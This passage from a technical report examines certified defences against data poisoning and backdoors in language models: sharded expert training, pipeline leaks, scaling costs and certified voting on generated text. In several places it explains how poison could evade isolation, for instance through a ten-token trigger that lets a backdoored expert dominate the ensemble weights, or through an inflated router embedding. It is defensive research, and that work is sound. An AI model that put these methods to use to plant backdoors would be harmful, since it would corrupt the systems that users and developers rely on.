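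A document inside the sample, by contrast, can change which words count as unusual, how the method compresses them and where the centres lie, so it could move documents in any number of clusters. The operator can avoid this by choosing the centres from a separate, trusted collection and fixing them before looking at the crawl. Each document's shard would then depend on that document alone, though the centres may describe the crawl less well.

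An attacker can still target a C-BTM cluster by writing about its subject, and the cluster assignment is harder to hide with a secret key than a hash-based assignment.

### Joining experts inside one network

BTM produces a collection of models, which is awkward for a developer who wants to fine-tune a single assistant. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by joining the experts into a mixture-of-experts network. Each layer of such a network contains several alternative blocks, and a router chooses which of them process each token.

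The developers made three copies of Llama-2 7B, which Meta had already pretrained, and trained them separately on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia text. They used the original Llama-2 7B as a fourth, general expert. To combine the four, they kept each expert's feedforward blocks, which hold much of a language model's capacity, and averaged the attention layers and remaining weights. They then trained the combined network for another 80 billion tokens on data from all four experts, including the original Llama-2 data.

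Joint training used only about 15% of the tokens added after the seed, but it ended the isolation. A poisoned document could then influence any part of the network, and removing one set of feedforward blocks no longer removed all the influence of the data those blocks were trained on. Training only the router afterwards would not restore isolation, because the averaged attention layers already contain contributions from every expert.

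The separate models could still vote before merging. A vote among the three new experts could certify robustness to at most one change in their training data, provided that Llama-2 itself was trustworthy. The merged Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) model has no comparable guarantee.

### FlexOlmo and data owners who can leave

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps much more of the separation in a merged network. It is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without handing over their data, and that may later want to withdraw.

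A developer first trains a public model. Each data owner takes a copy and adds an expert, a second set of feedforward blocks that start as copies of the public ones. The owner trains only these new blocks and the expert's entry in the router. Everything inherited from the public model, including the attention layers, stays frozen. The public model thus serves as a fixed reference point that lets separately trained experts work together. The developer then combines all the owners' blocks and router entries into one network, without needing to train on the combined data. An owner can leave by having their expert removed.

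In the untuned version, an owner's data affects only that owner's blocks and router entry, so the deletion guarantee is strong, although it does not cover other owners' copies of the same text. An optional last step weakens the guarantee. The developer trains a classifier for each owner to find public documents that resemble the owner's private ones, then tunes all the router entries together on the selected documents. One owner's data can therefore affect the other owners' router entries, and removing that owner's expert would not undo this. The operator would have to tune the router again without that owner.

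Even without tuning, FlexOlmo provides no poisoning certificate, because its experts don't vote separately. Several experts can process the same token, and one poisoned expert can alter the signal passed to later layers. An operator could recreate the networks that the owners originally trained by pairing each owner's expert with the public model, then let these pairs vote. Shi and colleagues did not test this arrangement. With seven owners, it could tolerate at most three malicious ones, as long as the public model was clean.

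Shi and colleagues trained the public model on one trillion tokens. They report a total of 400 billion for the experts, although seven owners at 50 billion each would make 350 billion. About 71% of the training tokens therefore lie outside any certificate over the experts, or about 74% if the experts' total is 350 billion. For an individual expert, the share is around 95%, because it starts from the public model and adds only 50 billion tokens.

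A larger experiment started with a model trained on four trillion tokens, trained it for another 50 billion, and then added two experts trained for 50 billion tokens each. Almost 98% of the training happened before the split.

The seven private collections were simulated, and the way the researchers made them shows how an attacker might bypass the experts. A classifier took news and creative writing out of a web corpus, and the remainder became the public mix. Poisoned text written like an ordinary web page would have gone into the public model and from there into the whole network, whereas poisoned text written like a news article would probably have reached only the news expert.

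### When the seed itself may contain poison

A backdoor in the seed is especially troublesome because every expert inherits it. If it survives their separate training, all the experts may give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. The vote would then be unanimous, which gives the largest possible radius. A certificate over the experts' data would still be correct, but it would only cover changes to that data, with the poisoned seed held fixed.

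It is uncertain how often a backdoor would survive, because earlier experiments with further clean training gave mixed results and none of them branched a poisoned model into many experts. An operator therefore has no good reason to assume the next stage will remove a backdoor from the seed model.

The obvious remedy is to train the seed on text that the attacker could not have altered. In BTM's tests with experts of 125 million parameters, seeds trained only on Wikipedia gave an average perplexity of 20.5, compared with 20.0 for a seed trained on all eight domains. Even a seed trained only on JavaScript code beat an ordinary model with the same training budget. These results suggest that a useful seed doesn't need to cover everything the experts will learn. Neither Wikipedia nor public code is trustworthy by itself, so a developer might use licensed books and carefully checked reference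 works instead. It is unknown whether such a narrow seed would work for much larger models.

Using several seeds is another possibility. Suppose an operator trained eight seeds on separate parts of the seed data, then branched each into eight experts, for 64 in all. A poisoned document in the seed data could affect eight experts, and one in the experts' own data could affect one. If the attacker changed x seed documents and y expert documents, the answer would be safe as long as

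2(8x + y) ≤ a − m

By the same counting argument, a unanimous vote with ties going against the winner would tolerate 31 changes to the experts' data, or three changes to the seed data plus seven to the experts' data. However, the experts would need to be competent even though each seed would have only an eighth of the seed data.

Differential privacy could perhaps protect a seed against a few documents, but it would not replace trusted data against the attacks in the pretraining experiments. It limits how much one record can change the result of training. Under a setting of ε, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite advice that ε should be no more than 1 for meaningful privacy. At ε = 1, one document could make a harmful seed at most 2.7 times as likely. For ten documents, the limit grows to about 22,000 times,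 so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance could become a 2% risk. For 250 documents, the limit is useless. Common methods for training neural networks privately also allow a small probability that the limit fails.

### Leaks before training begins

Experts that start from random weights may still share a data pipeline. The earliest shared component is usually the tokenizer, which divides text into the units a model processes. Developers often build a tokenizer by repeatedly joining the pair of units that occurs most often in a sample of text. If two pairs are almost equally common, one extra document can change which pair the tokenizer joins. This would slightly change how the training data is divided into units for every expert.

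BTM and C-BTM both used the existing GPT-2 vocabulary. Nothing in the new corpus could change it, so data in one shard could not affect a model trained on another shard through the vocabulary. To exploit it, an attacker would have had to influence the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer. An operator can rule this out too by building a tokenizer from trusted text or training models that read individual bytes.

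Removing exact copies is safe when the operator assigns documents to shards by hashing their text, but not when the unit of poison is a website or a contributor. Suppose the pipeline keeps the first copy it finds, and an attacker republishes thousands of articles from other sites. If the pipeline reaches the attacker's site first, it deletes the originals. A single malicious source could then remove training data from every shard, even though all its own pages went to one. As with near-duplicates, the operator can prevent this by removing copies only within each shard.

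Some deduplication software can also delete text that isn't a duplicate. Shi and colleagues deduplicated Reddit posts with a Bloom filter, which saves memory by keeping only a compact record of earlier documents but occasionally flags a new document as a duplicate. Inserting one document can therefore cause the filter to discard an unrelated document later. In FlexOlmo this could affect only the Reddit expert, because the filter ran on that collection alone. If the same filter ran across the whole corpus, the unrelated document could belong to any shard.

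Deduplication causes the same difficulty for differential privacy. The usual guarantee applies to two training sets that differ by one record. If the data is deduplicated first, adding one record may remove several others, so the sets used for training can differ by more than one record.

Quality filters are safe when they judge each document separately by a fixed standard. Many pipelines instead keep a fixed proportion of the highest-scoring documents, so a new document can push another below the cutoff. At most one other document enters or leaves for each insertion, so d is 2, which roughly halves the radius. The operator can recover the full radius by choosing a cutoff score in advance and keeping everything above it.

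More complicated selection rules can spread the effect further. For the Reddit collection, Shi and colleagues searched posts using questions based on an academic test, kept the five best matches for each question, and chose 151 forums by their number of matches. One new post could replace another in the top five and move a forum above or below the threshold, which would add or remove all of that forum's posts. Since FlexOlmo gives the whole collection to one expert, d stays at 1. If an operator scattered the same posts across many shards, d could be higher.

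A filter may also be a trained model. If the operator trains it on pages from the current crawl, a poisoned page can change how it filters every other page. A filter trained earlier prevents this, but its own training data may also have included poisoned web pages. Shi and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite the Reddit posts as academic questions and answers. A backdoored rewriting model could insert the same poison into many shards. The certificate therefore depends on trusting every such model, as well as the seed.

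Training choices can also carry information between shards. Developers often set the learning rate, the length of training or the proportions of different data after looking at the whole corpus. If the total token count determines how long every expert trains, one document that changes the count changes all the experts. The operator can avoid this by choosing these settings in advance using trusted data. BTM joins documents end to end and cuts them into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so an extra document may shift every later sequence in a domain. This doesn't affect the certificate as long as the operator divides the corpus first and joins the documents separately in each shard.

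### Training the experts to be assistants

After pretraining, a developer usually trains a model on examples of instructions and good answers. If all the experts learn from the same examples, one poisoned example can affect every vote. BTX produces a single network, which makes this kind of training easy, but the experts then no longer cast separate votes.

The certificate over the pretraining data still holds if the developer trains each expert separately on a trusted instruction set, because each expert still depends only on its own pretraining shard and on material outside the attacker's control. Trusting an instruction set is more realistic than trusting the pretraining corpus, because instruction sets are much smaller and developers can commission or check the examples. If developers cannot trust the instruction set, they can divide it into shards too and assign each shard to a fixed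 expert. A document changed at either stage would then affect only one expert, although each expert would see fewer instructions.

Using the experts to teach one another would break the separation again, as would using one expert's answers as examples for all of them. Training them with a shared reward model, which scores answers, would also break it if that model had learned from untrusted data. An operator could use a reward model trained on trusted judgements, provided it scored each expert's answers without comparing them with the others'.

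The table below applies these tests to the designs as their developers built them. Each radius is the largest possible when the vote is unanimous and ties go against the winner. This assumes that the pipeline is trusted and every expert can answer the question.

| Design | What the experts start from | Contact after the split | Does removing or retraining an expert delete its data? | Largest possible certificate |
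|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, 20 shards | Random weights | None | Yes | 9 changes, with a fixed assignment rule |
| SISA with transfer learning, 20 shards | A pretrained model | None | Only if the pretrained model had not seen the data | 9 changes, if the pretrained model is trusted |
| BTM, 8 domains | A seed trained on the same domains | None | No, because the seed saw the data | None as built; 3 with a separate, trusted seed and voting |
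| BTM, 64 domains | A seed for the first 8 experts, averages of earlier experts for the rest | Later experts inherit weights | Only for the last batch, if its text does not appear elsewhere | None as built; 31 if all branch from one trusted seed and vote |
| C-BTM, 128 clusters | OPT | None, but the cluster centres are shared | Only if neither OPT nor the clustering sample included the data | None as built; 63 with a trusted seed, fixed centres and voting |
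| BTX, 3 new experts | Llama-2 7B | Averaged layers, then joint training | No | None; 1 if the experts vote before merging and the seed is trusted |
| FlexOlmo, 7 owners | A public model trained on 1 trillion tokens | Optional joint tuning of the router | Yes for data held only by that owner, if the router is not tuned jointly | None as merged; 3 if owner-trained networks vote and the public model is trusted |

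## Whether enough experts can answer the same question

An expert that can't answer the question adds nothing to a certificate, even if it was trained in complete isolation. Tolerating ten changes requires at least 21 experts that give the same answer, so many experts have to be competent at the same thing. But developers usually train domain experts to fill each other's gaps, with one trained on legal opinions and another on computer code, so they have little use for a second legal expert.

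### Random shards make weaker language models

A hash spreads every kind of text across all the shards, so each expert learns from some of every kind. Li and colleagues compared this arrangement with their domain experts. They pooled the text of their eight domains, divided it at random into eight shards and otherwise followed the Branch-Train-Merge procedure, with half of the updates used to train a common seed. They also trained domain experts without a seed, and one ordinary model on all the text. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) for models of 1.3 billion parameters.

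| Model | The 8 training domains | 8 other domains | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts with a common seed | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| Domain experts without a seed | 13.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| One ordinary model | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Experts on random shards with a common seed | 17.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 |

Assigning data to shards at random, which suits the proof best, gave the worst predictions at all four model sizes tested, with perplexity 10% to 16% higher than the ordinary model's.

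Li and colleagues speculate that experts trained on random shards make correlated errors. Averaging models' predictions helps when their mistakes differ, because the mistakes partly cancel. Eight copies of one seed model, each trained further on the same mixture of text, probably make much the same mistakes.

The comparison also held total computing fixed, which put the random experts at a disadvantage. By the end, each expert had processed only about 56% as many tokens as the ordinary model. The domain experts had no more training than that, but they spent their separate phase on a single kind of text. A defender could use more computing and train every expert for longer. Eventually an expert would run out of new text, since its shard holds only an eighth of the corpus. Some repetition seems harmless, since Gururangan and colleagues went through a collection of academic papers about twice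 and saw no overfitting. It is unknown how many times an expert could train on a very small shard without overfitting.

Gururangan and colleagues also tried random clusters, with OPT as the seed model. The ensemble did worse than a single model trained with the same amount of computation, and it fell further behind as the number of clusters grew.

Even with clusters of related documents, the best number of experts was 8 for 21 billion training tokens and 16 for 168 billion. With more experts than that, each had too little text. Eight times as much data therefore only doubled the best number. If that pattern continued, the best number for 15 trillion tokens would be about 70, far short of 501. Two points are very weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers tried only powers of two. Exceeding the best number can also still be useful, since 128 clusters beat the single model.

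For all these results, both teams averaged the probabilities that the experts assigned to the next token, giving more weight to the experts that best suited the text. A certificate instead depends on the experts' votes, and correlated errors are partly an advantage in voting because experts that make the same mistakes agree with one another. A perplexity of 18.9 therefore shows that random shards make a weaker language model, but we can infer little from it about how large the certified radii would be. Neither team reports how often its experts agreed.

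### When only one expert has learned the subject

Splitting the data by domain gives better predictions, but it can leave only one expert competent to vote on a subject. Shi and colleagues separately tested the experts from the seven FlexOlmo owners. In the table, the matching expert is the one trained on the most relevant collection, and higher scores are better. A language model judged the poems and news articles.

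| Test | Public model | Matching expert | Next-best expert | Weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (two benchmarks) | 8.2 | 53.1 | 13.6 (educational text) | 1.7 (creative writing) |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 15.8 (mathematics) | 0.0 (three experts) |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 51.8 (educational text) | 8.6 (Reddit) |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 57.6 (educational text) | 42.6 (mathematics) |
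| Understanding scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 51.7 (educational text) | 32.7 (Reddit) |

The published scores limit how often a vote among the seven experts could give the right answer to a mathematics problem, although Shi and colleagues did not hold such a vote. The mathematics expert can solve 53.1% of the problems alone, but its single vote can't win outright, because even if the other six all give different wrong answers, the result is a seven-way tie. At least one more expert has to be right. The other six scores add up to 32.8%, so this can happen on at most 32.8% of the problems, and would happen on closer to 14% if the weaker experts mostly solve the same easy ones. Certifying a correct answer against one malicious owner takes at least three correct votes, which is possible on at most 16.4% of the problems.

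A plurality vote would therefore lose much of the benefit of training on the mathematics data. The operator could instead use only the mathematics expert's answers on mathematics problems. That would keep the 53.1%, but the radius would be zero because a single expert would decide each answer.

Compromises between the two did not solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues averaged the predictions of the two best-suited models for each input, as in BTM, the mathematics score was 23.1, less than half the expert's score. The merged FlexOlmo network scored 48.5, or 52.1 without optional router tuning. Its router can send mathematics to the mathematics expert, which preserves the skill but also the dependence on one owner's data.

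Sharing a starting point did not keep all the experts competent at general questions either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, the public model scored 55.9. After 50 billion tokens of separate training, the experts for educational text, Reddit and mathematics still scored between 50.6 and 56.5, but the other four had dropped to between 29.5 and 36.4, leaving roughly three of the seven useful for a vote on general knowledge.

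Experts trained on clusters of ordinary web text seem to overlap more in what they can do. Gururangan and colleagues tested 32 such experts on one another's clusters. Each did best on its own cluster, but many did reasonably well on others, especially the experts whose clusters featured everyday words such as "just" and "love". An expert trained on text about apps and phones did poorly on all the other clusters.

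They also tested 16 experts on six text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. Averaging all 16 gave 69.9% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for a single model trained on the same amount of text. The seed model, OPT, had already scored 65.3% before this training, so most of the ability came from the seed. This suggests that a certified model could get the broad competence that makes experts agree from a trusted seed, and the shards could add to it. Hashing would probably preserve that competence better than splitting by domain, because every shard would still contain general text. An operator who wanted to keep the domains could train several experts on each.

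### The price of a five-hundredth of the corpus

A scaling law gives a rough idea of how much worse an expert becomes when its shard is small. Such a law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The best-known version comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

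L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the last term is the penalty for having too little data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of those training runs from a published chart and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their refit has B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658, compared with 410.7 and 0.2849 in the original.

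If a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is divided among 501 experts, each gets about 30 billion. In the refitted formula, the data penalty rises from 0.032 for the whole corpus to 0.307 for one shard. This difference of 0.275 would make each expert's perplexity about 32% higher than that of a single model trained on the whole corpus. With the original formula, the increase is 42%. Model size appears in a separate term, so these percentages apply to models of any size, as long as each expert is as large as the single model. Training all 501 experts would take about as much computing as training the single model, because each expert processes only 1/501 of the tokens.

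| Experts | Largest radius | Tokens per expert | Rise in perplexity, refit | Rise in perplexity, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 714 billion | 7% | 11% |
| 101 | 50 | 149 billion | 15% | 22% |
| 501 | 250 | 30 billion | 32% | 42% |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 3 billion | 97% | 111% |

Both versions predict a loss of 2.30 for the small expert, which has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 30 billion tokens. Their predictions for the single model differ, at 2.02 and 1.94, because its 15 trillion training tokens are 30 times as many as any of the original runs used. Formulas of this kind become less accurate beyond the range of the data they were fitted to. On one set of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about two and a half times as large when the researchers extended it to bigger data sets. The percentages in the table are therefore only order-of-magnitude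 estimates.

The refit implies that an expert with 8 billion parameters, trained on one of 501 shards, would predict text about as well as a model with roughly 500 million parameters trained on the whole corpus.

Starting each expert from a trusted seed, a model trained on 100 billion trusted tokens, would reduce the 32% rise to about 16% if those tokens were as useful as the ones in the expert's shard. Hashed shards with such a seed are close to the arrangement that performed worst in Li and colleagues' test, but a language model with 501 experts might be worth having even if it is moderately weaker.

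### Facts that most shards lack

The damage is uneven, though an average over all text doesn't show it. Grammar and famous facts appear in every shard, but obscure facts don't.

If a fact appears in 50 documents, a hash would spread them over about 48 of the 501 shards, so about 453 experts would never train on it. A fact has to appear in about 350 documents for half of the experts to train on it even once, and in about 3,400 on average for all of them to do so. One exposure may also be too few for an expert to learn the fact.

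With 48 informed experts, the right answer could still get the most votes if the other experts' guesses are spread widely enough, but it will lose by a wide margin if the others all give the same plausible wrong answer.

Letting experts abstain would help. In an image experiment by Wang and colleagues, an expert that had no training image similar to the one in question returned a special symbol that did not count as a vote. The proof allows this because turning an abstention into a vote for a rival reduces the winner's lead by one, and the radius formula already assumes a loss of two. If all 48 informed experts gave the right answer and the other 453 abstained, the answer would have a radius of 23. The difficulty is getting language models to abstain when they lack the information to answer, and there is no known test of this with certified voting.

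Abstention can't help when a fact appears in only one document. An attacker who deletes that document removes the only evidence, so no defence that learns the fact from the corpus can certify it against deletions.

### Conclusions that take more than one document

Language models can also learn facts that no single document contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the rough distance or direction from cities with code names, such as "City 50337", to well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each hidden city had about 5,000 statements. Afterwards the model could often identify the city, its country or what people eat there, although no statement contained this information and the prompt included none of the statements.

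If a hash divided those statements among 501 experts, each expert would get about ten. Ten rough distances are in principle enough to locate a city, so each expert might still have the information it needs. It is much less certain that a model could learn from ten examples what GPT-3.5 learned from 5,000. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of examples that works or try dividing the data among several models.

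In another of their tasks, the model had to learn how biased a coin was from more than 100 separate flips. If those flips were divided among 501 experts, most experts would see none. With 5,000 flips, each would see about ten, and most could probably tell which side came up more often, so a vote would give the right answer. Voting on an exact probability would be harder, because the experts' estimates would differ and split the vote.

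Voting fails completely on a third task, in which each example gave only the parity of a sum of hidden bits (whether it was odd or even). Every bit can be worked out from enough of these parities, but knowing only that three bits add up to an odd number reveals nothing about any one of them. If each shard has too few examples, every expert has to guess, and counting 501 guesses does not recover the answer that the whole data set would have given.

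These abilities were unreliable even when the data wasn't split. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions in one such task, though GPT-4 did better on the tasks where the researchers compared the two. In all the experiments, the researchers also started with models that had already learned a great deal, including where Paris is, and trained them further. A trusted seed could provide that background, so the shards would need to supply only the new clues.

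Models may also learn which sources are reliable by comparing documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data supported the reliable sources. An expert trained on a small shard has less text to compare, so it might be easier to poison than a model trained on the whole corpus, though this is a guess.

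### Why no defence can protect what is hard to learn

The trade-off between the number of shards and the competence of each expert is unavoidable if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds for language models, which nobody has proved. Wang and colleagues state the conjecture for one input at a time. Under the conjecture, a learner trained on N samples can tolerate at most roughly N/n poisoned ones, where n is the number of clean samples it needs to give the best answer to that input with a fixed probability, say 90%. An attack succeeds when it makes that answer no more likely than a random guess.

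The reasoning behind it starts with two possible worlds in which the input has different right answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, the most that the probability of any event involving one sample can differ between the two worlds. If δ is small, samples from the two worlds look nearly alike, and Wang and colleagues prove that telling the worlds apart reliably takes a number of samples at least proportional to 1/δ. They also prove that an attacker can make N samples from one world look exactly like samples from the other by changing δN of them on average. So when the worlds are harder to tell apart, the learner needs more clean data and the attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of the samples.

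One of the proven cases of the conjecture resembles learning isolated facts. There are m possible questions with unrelated answers, so the learner can only memorise them. A learner needs on the order of m samples before it is likely to have seen the answer to a given question, and an attacker needs on the order of N/m changes. N/m is the average number of times each fact appears in the training set, so no defence can protect a fact that appears 50 times against much more than 50 poisoned samples. Voting with perfect abstention gave a radius of 23 in the example above, which is within a small factor of that limit.

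Partition voting comes close to the limit on other questions too. If the developer makes each shard size n, just large enough for an expert to be accurate, there are N/n shards. If a clear majority of the experts give the right answer, the certified radius is a fixed fraction of N/n.

Because n depends on the question, the conjecture also implies that no single number of shards suits a general-purpose model. A simple grammar question may require very little text to answer, so thousands of experts could vote on it, but the same experts might be unable to answer a question about a minor historical figure.

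### How accuracy fell on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi measured this trade-off on their ImageNet photographs, which belong to 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.53% of the test images correctly. The ensemble's accuracy was 35.92% with three shards and 18.29% with 16. Individually, the experts in the 16-shard ensemble were right 10.93% of the time, so voting recovered only a small part of the loss.

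Smaller shards and narrower networks both reduced accuracy. To save computing, Wang and Feizi narrowed each layer as the number of shards increased, down to a quarter of its full width for 16 shards. A defender could keep the experts at full size and might lose less accuracy.

Accuracy fell much less on easier versions of the task. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100, the single network scored 97.03% and the 16-shard ensemble scored 83.17%. This suggests that language model experts could probably agree on a choice between a few broad options even when the data is split far too finely for them to agree on exact wording.

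Wang and Feizi conclude that the number of shards a task allows is roughly the data set's size divided by the number of samples an expert needs to approach the desired accuracy. They call this the data-to-complexity ratio. It is close to the N/n of the conjecture, but a developer can estimate it directly by training single experts on smaller and smaller fractions of the data.

### What better learners would change

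The augmentation experiments with DPA show that a more data-efficient learner allows more shards. On CIFAR-10, the improved experts matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data, so Wang and colleagues could use twice as many shards. On traffic signs, the improved experts needed a quarter to a third as much data.

A similar improvement in pretraining would allow more shards at the same level of competence and reduce the disadvantage of a given number of shards compared with a single model. If a new training method made each token as useful as ten are now, then under the refitted scaling law the perplexity gap between one of 501 experts and a single model trained the same way would fall from 32% to about 13%. Stronger models help a certificate only if they are stronger because they learn more efficiently, since training a model on more untrusted text does not reduce n.

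An attacker could also need fewer poisoned examples to corrupt experts that learn more efficiently. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors in their ImageNet models by adding a black square to randomly chosen training images and changing the labels. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 67.36% of test images with one network but on only 0.35% with 16 shards. The certificate for 16 shards can never cover more than eight changes, so nearly all of this protection came from each expert needing many poisoned images to learn the backdoor. With a larger square and the same number of poisoned images, the backdoor worked about 99% of the time with either one network or 16 shards.

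An expert that can learn a rare fact from three documents might also learn a backdoor from three. The certified radius would not shrink, but the protection beyond it could become much smaller, including the hoped-for gap between 250 and 62,750 documents.

Developers could investigate how these effects balance out for language models by training only three of 501 experts, which would take about 0.6% of the computing needed for the full set. They could then measure how accurate such experts are and how often they agree. No published measurement of this kind is known for language models pretrained on hashed shards.

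## Turning expert votes into certified text

Even when the experts are isolated and competent, their separate predictions must be combined into one text by some rule. If the rule is to follow the most confident expert, one poisoned shard can determine the answer. The weightings that BTM and FlexOlmo use to favour suitable experts can fail in much the same way.

### How one expert can decide the output

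BTM weights the experts by how well they have predicted the text so far. In the rule that Li and colleagues use, the weight of expert j is

w_j = π_j P_j(context) / Σ_i π_i P_i(context)

where P_j(context) is the probability that the expert assigned to the context, and π_j is a starting weight estimated from 100 sequences of development text. The ensemble then averages the experts' next-token probabilities using these weights. An expert trained on court opinions predicts court opinions well, so it gets most of the weight when the prompt is one.

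A backdoored expert can gain weight in the same way. Suppose eight experts start with equal weights, and one was trained on poisoned documents containing a ten-token trigger. All eight predict the rest of the prompt equally well, but the poisoned expert gives each trigger token twice the probability that the others do. Over ten tokens, this multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by 2^10, or 1,024, so its share of the total weight is 1,024/1,031, or 99.3%. If the poisoned expert then gives the attacker's token a 90% chance of coming next, the ensemble gives that token an 89% chance, even if the other seven experts give it zero probability.

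A factor of two per token is a modest assumption. Backdoor poison usually repeats the trigger in every document, so an expert trained on it will probably predict the trigger far better than experts trained without it. The poisoned expert's weight also grows as the answer continues, because that expert predicts the harmful text better than the others do.

Equal weights would not solve the problem. Suppose the seven clean experts all favour the same next token but give it a probability of only 12%, which is common in open-ended text. The attacker's token then has the higher average probability, 11.25% against 10.5%.

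FlexOlmo has a similar weakness in its router. Shi and colleagues let each data owner train one row of the router, an embedding of their data. At each layer, the router multiplies every row by the token's internal representation to get a score, keeps the four highest-scoring experts, and weights each in proportion to e raised to its score. If four experts each score 2, each gets a quarter of the weight. If a malicious owner makes their embedding five times as long, their expert scores 10 instead and gets 99.9%. The operator could rescale all the embeddings to the same length, but the owner also supplies the expert's feedforward blocks and could make their output arbitrarily large. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed more generally in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* that backdoors can exploit routing in mixture-of-experts models.

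If the experts vote, an expert's confidence no longer matters. In the example with equal weights, the clean token wins by seven votes to one, however much probability the poisoned expert gives its own token. The operator can still favour suitable experts by setting the weights with a router trained only on trusted data. But the certificate must then cover the case where the attacker poisons the experts with the most weight, so the radius shrinks as the weights become more unequal.

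### Stability and validity

A vote certifies one choice, but generating a text requires many, and most changes to a text are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two properties. A text is stable against r changes to the training data if no r changes could alter any of its tokens. It is valid against r changes if no r changes could make the ensemble produce a text from a specified harmful set.

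If someone asks how to clean a worktop, it makes no difference whether the answer begins with "You should" or "To clean", so stability matters little here. Validity matters more, because a poisoned answer might recommend mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas.

The ordinary vote certificate covers the stability of a single token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduced Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many experts' votes an attacker would have to control to make a particular token win. As before, the calculation assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to control an expert's vote.

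The attacker's best strategy is to take votes from the leading token until it is level with the runner-up, then from both, and so on, giving every captured vote to the target. If the target starts with v votes and loses all ties, x captures are enough when

Σ max(0, V_c − (v + x − 1)) ≤ x

where the sum runs over the other tokens and V_c is the number of votes for token c. After x captures the target has v + x votes, so every rival must end up with at most v + x − 1. The left side counts the votes that the attacker has to take from rivals above that limit.

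In the earlier example, 12 experts voted for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. Ties went against A, so an attacker could make C win by capturing five of A's voters, which would leave A and C level on 7 votes. An operator who wants to rule out C can prevent this by adopting a fixed tie rule that favours A over C. C would then need more votes than A, which takes six captures, so the guarantee against C holds for up to five changes.

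Validity can hold even when stability fails. If 20 experts split 8–8–4 across three tokens, changing one vote can alter the result, so the winning token has no stability certificate. But the attacker must capture four experts to make the third token win, because it must overtake both leaders. Comparing it with only one leader would suggest that three are enough.

### From one token to a whole text

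The experts generate text one token at a time. Each expert votes for the next token based on the prompt and the tokens already chosen, and the operator appends the winner, until the end-of-text token wins. This complicates certification because each vote depends on the earlier results. If poisoned data changes the third token, every later vote is based on a different text, and the radius calculated for the tenth token no longer applies.

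Even so, the smallest radius of any token covers the whole text. Let r_i be the radius of token i, calculated from the votes that the experts actually cast, and let R be the smallest of these radii. Suppose the experts were instead trained on any training set within R changes of the actual one. They read the same prompt, and R is no larger than r_1, so they elect the same first token. If they have elected the same first i tokens, they are reading the same text that the actual experts read when voting for token i + 1. R is no larger than r_{i+1}, so they elect the same token again. By induction, the whole text is the same, including where it ends.

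One close vote can therefore ruin the certificate for a long text. If the experts split evenly between "big" and "large" in the second sentence, the whole text has a radius of zero, even if they agree on every other token. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also report how many tokens from the start of an answer are stable against a given number of changes.

To rule out a harmful sentence, they give the experts the prompt and the first part of that sentence, then calculate how many captures it would take to elect the next harmful token. They repeat this at every position and again take the smallest result. This is more cautious than necessary for ruling out a single exact sentence. The attacker has to win the vote at every position, so blocking the harmful token at one position is enough, and the operator could use the largest radius instead. The smallest radius also prevents the ensemble from continuing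 a harmful sentence that has already begun.

Validity covers only the exact wording that the operator has listed. It doesn't cover the same bad advice in other words or after a different opening. Nobody can list every way of recommending bleach and ammonia, so validity suits outputs with a limited number of possibilities, such as commands to software.

### Voting on phrases and conversations

The experts can each write several tokens separately between votes, and the ensemble then picks the most popular phrase. The same proof works for phrases, and the experts have to wait for one another less often. But the votes are more likely to be split. If each of 20 experts independently agreed with the majority 90% of the time on each token, a typical token would get 18 votes, but only about 12 experts would agree on a whole five-token phrase. The radius would fall from 7 to 5 if the other votes all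 went to different phrases, and to 1 if they all went to the same one.

Ghitu and Wicker found that certificates for five-token phrases were about as good as those for single tokens near the start of an answer, and considerably better later on. They explain that the experts often settled into stock refusals, partly because each shard held little data. A high radius for such a phrase is a valid guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the experts independently worked out a good answer.

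Ghitu and Wicker also consider conversations. If a user who gets harmful advice asks "Are you sure?", the attacker may need the second answer to be harmful too. Poison that changes one answer may not change the other, so requiring the attacker to succeed every time can give a stronger certificate.

Suppose three experts answer three prompts. Each prompt gets two safe votes and one harmful vote, with a different expert casting the harmful vote each time. An attacker can change any single answer by capturing one expert. But each expert already voted for the harmful answer on one prompt, so capturing that expert doesn't change the vote there, and the safe answer survives. Changing all three answers therefore requires capturing two experts.

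For larger cases, Ghitu and Wicker use an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the largest number of answers that any choice of captured experts could change. The remaining answers are safe, although the certificate does not identify which ones.

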